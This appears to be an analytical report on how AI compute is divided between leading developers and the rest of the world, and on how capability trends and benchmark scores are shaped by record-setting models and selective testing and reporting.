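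The 2025 estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo is not an ideal source, because OpenAI is a competitor and was trying to impress investors. However, Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which sets a minimum for the estimate. Reported spending suggests a lower figure than the memo's, because Anthropic's compute bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity was supposedly about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference.

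To estimate DeepMind's computing power, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and estimates that 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the running total, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because it assumes that about half of Meta's running chips go to its AI lab, a split that Epoch AI describes as "vibe-sy".

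SpaceXAI's figure comes from analysis of its two large data centres in Memphis, which had about 554,000 H100-equivalents between them, plus an allowance for smaller sites and rented chips. That explains the narrow interval. (The methodology now gives a slightly higher total of 635,000.)

### The leaders' share

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but some were still in transit, in storage or waiting for power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, which leaves about 16 million running.

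The five developers' 6.1 million chips are 31% of the chips sold and 38% of the chips running. The second figure is better because the estimates for the developers also count only installed chips. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million chips would have been running. The five developers' share would then be about 47%, after lowering the estimates for DeepMind and Meta to reflect the longer delay.

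Errors in the individual estimates should partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the five developers together had between 5 and 7.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 32% to 46% of the 16 million. The real range is somewhat wider, because several of the estimates rely on the same assumptions about chips and delays. The OpenAI estimate also probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might amount to a quarter of OpenAI's own compute. Counting them would raise the five developers' share from 38% to 41%. On nearly any of these assumptions, the five used less than half of the world's AI compute.

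Nobody has a full breakdown of the other 10 million or so, but estimates exist for some large parts. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Meta had about 800,000 H100-equivalents running outside its AI lab. Most of these presumably ran recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Recommenders are now large neural networks of the same general type as language models, and Meta credits them with much of its recent growth in viewing time. Google had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents running outside DeepMind, divided between recommenders, other products and cloud customers. Anthropic was one of those customers, so the leaders' total already includes part of Google's 1.8 million. Chinese companies owned about a million of the chips sold.

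You's list of likely users of the remainder includes smaller language model developers, companies that run open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and developers of AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own AI labs, of unknown size.

The world total of AI computing power does not describe a typical AI developer any better than the leaders' figures do, because much of it belongs to a few giant companies that use it to rank posts and place advertisements.

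### Which growth rate?

Several growth rates are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period or date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute in use | 3.7x, then 4.5x | 2024, then 2025 |
| All AI chips sold to date | about 3x | 2025 |
| New chips sold each quarter | about 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4x | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | November 2026 |

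The second and third rows are compatible because the second describes the accumulated stock of chips, while the third, from Epoch AI in October 2026, describes the flow of new ones. If 6.7 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2024 and 13.3 million more were sold in 2025, the stock reached 20 million. If sales then grow 2.5x, chipmakers add 33 million in 2026 and the stock reaches 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If sales grow 2.5x again in 2027, the stock grows about 2.6x. The stock grew faster than sales in 2025 because it had started so small, and its growth rate should now settle towards that of sales. This is consistent with Epoch AI's November 2026 report that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year.

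Spending is harder to compare with the rest. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so tripling spending in a year would buy about 3.9 times as much compute. But You also noted that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by around 30% in early 2026. A developer paying those prices for everything would get only 2.3 times as much compute for triple the money. Many contracts fix prices for years, so OpenAI's growth probably lies between the two.

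The leading developers' combined computing power grew 4.2x in 2025, based on the table of developers, while everyone else's grew about 2.8x. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates up to September 2024 add up to about 5.0 million H100-equivalents. With the same one-quarter delay, that is the stock running at the end of 2024. The total running stock therefore grew 3.2x in 2025, from 5.0 to 16 million H100-equivalents, and the leaders' share rose from 29% to 38%.

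The leaders probably gained share in 2025, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. If the calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill is right for both years, OpenAI's computing power grew 3.2x, from 506,000 to 1.64 million, which matches the world's growth. Anthropic's apparent growth of 5.7x compares a 2024 estimate based on spending with a 2025 estimate based on power, so some of it could come from the change in method. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta rely on even rougher guesses than the 2025 figures about how their parent companies divided their chips.

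### How much one developer adds to the total

A company can grow much faster than the world and still account for little of the world's growth, if it starts small. The share of total growth that comes from one group is

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{s\,(g-1)}{G-1}$$

where *s* is the group's share at the start, *g* is the factor by which the group grows, and *G* is the factor by which the total grows. The top of the fraction is what the group adds and the bottom is what the whole world adds, both measured against the world's starting amount.

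OpenAI accounted for about 10% of the growth in AI compute in 2025. It started the year with 5.8% of the total stock (386,000 out of 6.7 million). Its compute then grew 4.5x while the stock of chips sold grew 3x, so its share of the growth was 5.8% × (4.5 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1).

This calculation is inconsistent because it compares chips that OpenAI was running with chips that the world had bought. If we count running chips for both, OpenAI started with 7.7% of the world total, the world total grew by a factor of 3.2, and OpenAI contributed about 12% of the increase. All five leaders together contributed about 42%. The other 58% came from users outside the five, so a forecast of the world total based only on the leaders' plans would have missed that part.

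This share can change quickly. By the same formula, if the five leaders began a year with 38% of the world total and again grew 4.2x while the total grew 3.2x, they would contribute 55% of that year's growth, up from 42%.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

A group that grows faster than the total takes a larger and larger share of it, and the share cannot pass 100%. Epoch AI illustrates the consequence with round numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Each year their share rises by a third, so after *t* years it is

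$$0.20 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

The two companies' combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as total production.

The squeeze on everyone else would begin earlier. At the start, when the leaders have 20% of the world's compute, everyone else's can still grow 2.75x a year. When the leaders reach half, it can only double each year. Once they pass two-thirds, a little over four years in, everyone else's compute has to shrink in absolute terms. Those users would include cloud customers with signed contracts and advertising businesses that earn a great deal from their chips, and they would not give them up easily. Either chip production would have to speed up or the leaders' growth would have to slow well before they reached 80%.

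The timing is very sensitive to the growth rates, as a few variations show.

| Starting share | Leaders' growth | World growth | Share doubles after | Share would reach 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 4x | 3x | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 4x | 2.6x | 1.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 20% | 3x | 2.6x | 4.8 years | 11.2 years |
| 38% (all five) | 4x | 3x | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |

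With the slower world growth reported in November 2026, the leaders can keep outgrowing the world total for about two fewer years if they continue at 4x. If they slow to 3x, they can do so for more than a decade. You's argument is therefore good evidence that the leaders' faster growth is temporary, but weak evidence about when it will end.

Leading developers cannot ease the limit on their combined computing power by trading capacity with each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The $15 billion annual fee also covers some of Colossus 2. The deal increased Anthropic's compute and reduced what was available to SpaceXAI, so the five companies' total did not change.

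If the leading developers had absorbed most of the supply, they could keep growing their computing power 4x a year only if production sped up. Total spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year even after allowing for better chips, and triple if chips improved at the historical 30% a year. A forecast by You put that spending at close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. The biggest buyers have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June 2026 that their investment would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

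Recent revenue and financing evidence makes it more plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep buying a larger share of the world's AI computing power for a while. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth. There is still a limit to how large their share can get, and they would move closer to it as their share grew.

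### Training, experiments and serving users

A developer uses its chips mainly to train the models it releases, to run the experiments and discarded attempts that come before them, and to serve users. Experiments, discarded attempts and serving users together account for most of a leading developer's spending on compute.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending on research and training | Final training runs as a share of research and training |
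|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | not available |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | not available |
| MiniMax | about 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | about 95% | 12.3% |

The Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai figures in the first column are based on spending data that Epoch AI compiled for all or part of 2025. Anthropic's are somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

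The last column comes from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the estimated number of operations behind each released model to calculate what the chips would have cost to rent, then compared the total with the company's reported spending on research compute over a year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less on research compute, $141 million and $216 million, but final runs were also a minority of their spending.

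MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and excluding that model's family lowers the share to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending, and final runs take a larger share of operations than of spending because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long, carefully prepared run does.

OpenAI's total compute bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending on research and training rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, while spending on serving users rose from about $2 billion to about $8 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the increase therefore went to serving users rather than to making better models.

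Growth in a company's fleet therefore only loosely predicts growth in its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that the final run shrank from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while OpenAI's yearly research compute budget was projected to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion. The largest run can also grow faster than the fleet. If OpenAI had put half of its 2025 research compute into a single model, that run would have cost about eight times as much as all the final runs in its 2024 budget combined. A developer that can no longer increase its share of the world's chips could still set training records for several years by taking compute away from experiments and users.

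## Do capability trends describe only the best models?

Published capability trends come from an even narrower selection of models than compute trends do. By mid-August 2026, Epoch AI had scores on its capabilities index for 230 models, but its trend lines pass through only 23 of them, all from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The same scores can help show whether the other 207 follow a different trend.

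### From test results to a trend line

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest came from outside sources, whose set-ups vary.

Many sets of capabilities and difficulties fit these scores equally well, because adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. To pick one set, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes the scale using the scores of two well-known models.

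Analysts use release dates and training compute only after scoring the models, when they fit a line to the series of record scores. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that line rises 0.55 units a year (0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points.

An initial filter also drops any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Obscure models are presumably the most likely to be dropped. Ho and colleagues got very similar results with other filters, but their main results concern the frontier, where models have plenty of benchmark scores.

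METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, with task length in place of benchmark difficulty:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes skilled people time *t*, *h* is its 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* is 1. METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each model, so a weak model's results don't affect a strong model's horizon.

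The trend line in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is also fitted to record-setting models, drawn only from those METR chose to test. According to METR, one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, followed by checks for cheating, and usually lasts at least one to two weeks. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and it warns readers not to treat its list of measured models as a complete record of the most capable ones. The list, whose latest addition dates from May 2026, has no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, although it includes weaker open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.

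The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

The record-setting models are also the hardest to measure, because they solve most of the test tasks. An analysis by METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at just under 12 hours, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when counting only the tasks METR has kept private. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. This uncertainty affects the trend less than the estimates for individual models. Between GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the doubling time averages about 4.5 months, or 5 months using the lower figure for Opus 4.6.

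*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from METR's method, because each extra task a model solves multiplies its horizon on the curve, and METR mainly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. The criticism of how METR selects models is largely fair, although some open-weight models are exceptions. The argument about the curve is overstated, because the curve doesn't determine when a model will solve the extra tasks. The doubling time has also halved, which would not have happened if the method guaranteed a steady trend.

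### How much could more releases explain?

The best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few, even if nobody is improving. Suppose that every new model's score is a random draw from the same bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected best of *n* models is then

$$\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and *Φ* is the share of the curve below *x*. The product *nφ(x)Φ(x)^(n−1)* is the chance density for one of the *n* draws landing at *x* with all the others below it.

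Converting this to ECI points requires the standard deviation of model scores. In Epoch AI's table, it is about 6 points for the 60 models from 2025 and about 5.3 for the 58 from 2026. The table below assumes 6.

| Number of models | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In ECI points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 15.0 |
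| 200 | 2.75 | 16.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 19.4 |

Going from 10 models to 100 raises the expected best score by about 6 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 4 more. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Even if the number of releases grew tenfold every year, that growth would explain less than half of the rise at first, and a smaller share each year after.

The real increase in the number of models was far smaller. Epoch AI's table has 112 models from 2023 and 2024 and 230 by August 2026. That growth alone would raise the expected best score by about 1.5 points. The record rose by nearly 20 points over that time, from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Even if the true spread of scores were twice as wide, the extra releases would account for only 3 of those 20 points.

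Counting records is a check that doesn't assume a bell curve or a particular spread. If models are not improving, the newest of *n* models has a 1 in *n* chance of being the best so far. Adding up those chances for the 113th to the 230th model gives 0.7 expected records, but there were 11. Two of these, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were upgraded versions of recent record-setters, so they were hardly independent draws, but the remaining nine are still far more than luck would produce.

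So the frontier trend mostly reflects better models. But this calculation doesn't show whether the whole field is improving or only the top.

### Who sets the records

Epoch AI keeps separate record series for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and for earlier models that don't.

| Developer | Non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025 | Reasoning records, September 2024 to June 2026 |
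|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 |

No other developer set a record. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, came closest, scoring 146.9 in July 2025 when the record was 147.5.

GPT-4 held the overall lead for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's table lists the same 17 changes, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another, so the total overstates the competition between developers.

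Some records were also set by tiny margins. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5, while the 90% intervals for such models are three to five points wide. Keeping only the highest scores favours models that were a little lucky in testing. This makes the trend line slightly too high, but it should have little effect on the slope if the luck is about the same size each year.

Which model ranks first also depends on the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall, but Epoch AI scored Fable 5.1 higher on software engineering, 167 to 164. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

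Leading developers also release models that score well below the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant within two weeks of each other in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6, a gap larger than a year of frontier progress.

### Reasoning models and the change of pace

Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The slower rate also describes record-setting models, because it is based on the ten best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. That series ends in February 2025 because Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model. The two rates therefore mostly compare the same few companies before and after a change of method, and they have little to do with the gap between leaders and everyone else.

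The reasoning line also starts nearly 5 points higher, at 137.3 in September 2024 against 132.7 for the non-reasoning line. Its steeper slope has held up so far. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, and it gives about 165.5 for mid-September, close to GPT-6 Astra's 166.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more formally for a change of pace, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added one more data point, and repeated this.

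On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted worse than two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't give a very precise estimate of the current rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can use those checks to train models automatically. People who use the same models for other kinds of work may have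 seen less acceleration.

Ho and colleagues had dated a similar break to April 2024, when the slope of their frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This result is weak evidence by itself, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Epoch AI ran its April test on four versions of the data. Three used only record-setting models and filled the gaps between releases in different ways, so that a faster release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress. The fourth used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The acceleration appears in all four versions, so selecting only record-setters probably didn't produce it, though even the broadest version covers only three companies.

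A record series can also hide a change within a single company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (1.5 to 2.8 times). That figure includes models Anthropic had not yet released, and an earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest of them was 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, with only the public models, one could still argue for a single jump rather than a faster trend. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

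The public ECI scores are consistent with a speed-up at Anthropic. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then to Claude Fable 5. The later rate is about 18 if the period ends with Fable 5.1 instead. The overall frontier kept rising along the same straight line because Anthropic began the period behind OpenAI, and much of its gain only closed that gap.

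### Fitting a trend to the middle

Quantile regression is the standard way to ask whether the middle of a group is moving at the same speed as the top. Ordinary regression draws a line through the average. Quantile regression draws it so that a chosen share of the points, *τ*, lies below. It does this by finding the line with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for each point is

$$\rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ (\tau-1)u & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

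and *u* is the actual score minus the line's value. With *τ* at 0.5, a point 10 above the line costs 5 and so does a point 10 below, which gives the median. With *τ* at 0.98, a point 10 above costs 9.8 and a point 10 below costs only 0.2, so the line moves up until about 98% of the points are beneath it.

Unlike a record, a percentile doesn't tend to rise just because there are more models. The 98th percentile of a bell curve is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean whether there are a hundred models or ten thousand. An analyst could use quantile regression to fit trends for the median (*τ* = 0.5) and the 98th percentile (*τ* = 0.98) to the same models and compare the slopes.

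The largest study of this kind, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), describes the best models. It used about 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and some 2,400 more that the researchers tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a slightly smoothed 0.98 quantile of scores against training compute rather than time. This curve estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

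They then checked a curve fitted to one period against models from the next, between mid-2024 and March 2025. If nothing had changed, 98% of the new models should have scored below the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. Mathematics was the main exception, with more new models above the curve than expected. On those four benchmarks, higher scores among the best open-weight models would have had to come mainly from more compute, so a developer with a fixed budget could not expect its scores to rise with the headline trend.

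In the newest models, the mathematics curve rose mainly at the high-compute end. Yet over the whole period, the same study found that the best expected score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the same mathematics test, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The results probably differ because parameters and compute are different measures of size. A recent 13-billion-parameter model can train on far more text than an old one, and so use much more compute.

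These results describe the top 2% of models at each level of compute. Zhang and colleagues' data would be well suited to estimating a median trend over time, but their boundaries don't provide one.

### The middle of the tested field

Epoch AI's table allows a rough comparison because it also lists models that set no record. The figures below use only models released between 1 January and 13 August of each year, so the three groups are exactly a year apart.

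| ECI score | 2024 (38 models) | 2025 (43 models) | 2026 (58 models) | Gain, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 130.0 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| 90th percentile | 128.0 | 146.3 | 158.6 | 12.3 |
| Median | 121.0 | 140.6 | 152.1 | 11.5 |
| 10th percentile | 101.3 | 133.1 | 144.8 | 11.7 |

In the latest year, scores across the whole field rose by about 12 points, and the median gained only slightly less than the best. The year before, the median gained 19.6 points and the best gained 20. On this evidence, the growth rate of the best models also describes the median tested model well, although their scores do not.

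The 10th percentile's 32-point rise between 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect a change in which models the data include. The 2024 group includes several very small models, such as Google's Gemma 2B and the smaller versions of the coding model StarCoder 2, and later groups have few like them. This problem is worse for comparisons that start in 2023. About half of the 50 models from that year have 13 billion parameters or fewer, while the smallest size named among the 2026 models is 31 billion. The full-year median rose from 104 in 2023 to 122 in 2024, far faster than the frontier, but much of that rise must come from small models dropping out of the table.

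Following the same developers over time avoids some of this problem. Seven developers have a general-purpose flagship in the table by August 2024 and newer models in 2026. Over two years, the best score rose by 33 points at OpenAI, 32 at Anthropic, 31 at Alibaba and DeepSeek, 30 at Google and 26 at Meta, but only 15 at the French company Mistral. Most established developers have therefore roughly kept pace with the frontier. But this comparison covers only developers that kept releasing models, so it would leave out a company that gave up training large models in 2025.

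Between the 2025 and 2026 groups, the median rose 14 points for models from the five leading developers (from 141 to 155) and 10 points for models from all other developers (from 139 to 149). This is weak evidence of a real difference in pace, because the other developers' 2025 group has only 11 models and their 2026 group includes newcomers and more small versions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the median for the whole table applies equally to both sets of developers.

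The five leading developers made 32 of the 58 models from 2026, and eight other companies made the rest. Almost none of the thousands of smaller and specialised models on public leaderboards are included. There seems to be no good published series tracking the median of all released models, because there is little incentive to produce one. Testing takes money and staff time, and a model far below the record won't change a record trend. Open-weight models are also harder for METR to test, because it has to find a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

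Zhang and colleagues also designed a way to choose which models to test, and recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget, or 5% on some benchmarks. Their method selects models by size and training compute, without using their scores, so a similar sample could probably be enough to estimate a median trend as well.

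## How do selective testing and reporting shape benchmark trends?

Developers make most of the decisions behind the scores in benchmark trends, such as which test to run, which version of the model to enter, what software to run it with and whether to publish the result. They also benefit from high scores. The companies that set records have the most money and the most model versions to choose from, so selection could exaggerate their lead. It could also make progress look too fast, but only if the exaggeration grows over time.

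### Choosing which benchmarks to report

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of results they have picked themselves, and some of the tests may be their own. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic presented with results on BioMysteryBench, a biology test the company had built.

Developers can make a model look more capable by picking tests that suit it, because models have specialities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Suppose a model's results on ten tests scatter around its overall level with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. If its developer publishes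 only the best five, the published average will be about 3 points too high, equal to two or three months of frontier progress.

A developer can also be involved in a test that somebody else runs. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed not to disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft think such a deal invalidates the whole idea of evaluation. That seems too strong, because they offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers of the o3 result should have been told about the arrangement.

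### Choosing among private variants

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores, and a model with a 20-point lead over another beats it about 53% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published a score for only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

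Testing many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Each measured score contains some random error, because only a limited number of people have voted, and the developer will tend to pick the variant with the luckiest votes. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, then

$$\text{expected inflation} = \sigma\, m_k$$

where *m_k* is the expected highest of *k* draws from a standard bell curve, as in the earlier calculation for record scores.

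An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an idea of *σ*. They entered two identical copies of one small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, *σ* was about 11.

| Variants tested | *m_k* | Expected inflation if *σ* is 11 | Expected inflation if *σ* is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
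| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 11 points |

The last column agrees with the organisers' own estimate. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size. A summary box gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed scores would vary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, puts the effect for identical variants at "an order of magnitude less than claimed". The critics are right about gains from luck alone, since gaining 100 points from 10 equally good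 variants would require a standard deviation (*σ*) of 65 points.

Real variants are not equally good, however. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of *τ*, the chosen variant's expected published lead over the average variant is

$$m_k\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

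and luck accounts for a share *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of it. With 27 variants and both standard deviations at 11, the expected lead is about 31 points, half of it luck. The other half is a real advantage, although only in what Arena's voters like. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That may be so, but a rival that entered one version didn't get the same help, and the voters' favourite need not be better at other work.

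A lucky margin shrinks if voting continues after release. For example, an 11-point lucky margin from 3,000 test votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This would help readers who wait for those votes, but not those who read the leaderboard on launch day.

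The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can enter as many variants as the site has room for. It also points out that it publishes only the score of the model that the developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison finds this unconvincing, because a developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release. LMArena and the paper's researchers both have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

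With Llama 4, the problem went beyond one leaderboard. Branford and Kraft cite an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. An index that combined those results would not describe any single model that people could download.

The Arena also gives less information about ordinary models than about leading ones. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the small company Reka never got above 3.3%. LMArena shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, and 64% of those were open-weight. Fewer votes mean a larger *σ*, so the middle of the field is harder to follow there than the top.

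### Choosing settings and software

The harness, the software around a model during a test, gives the model tools and memory and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

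| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

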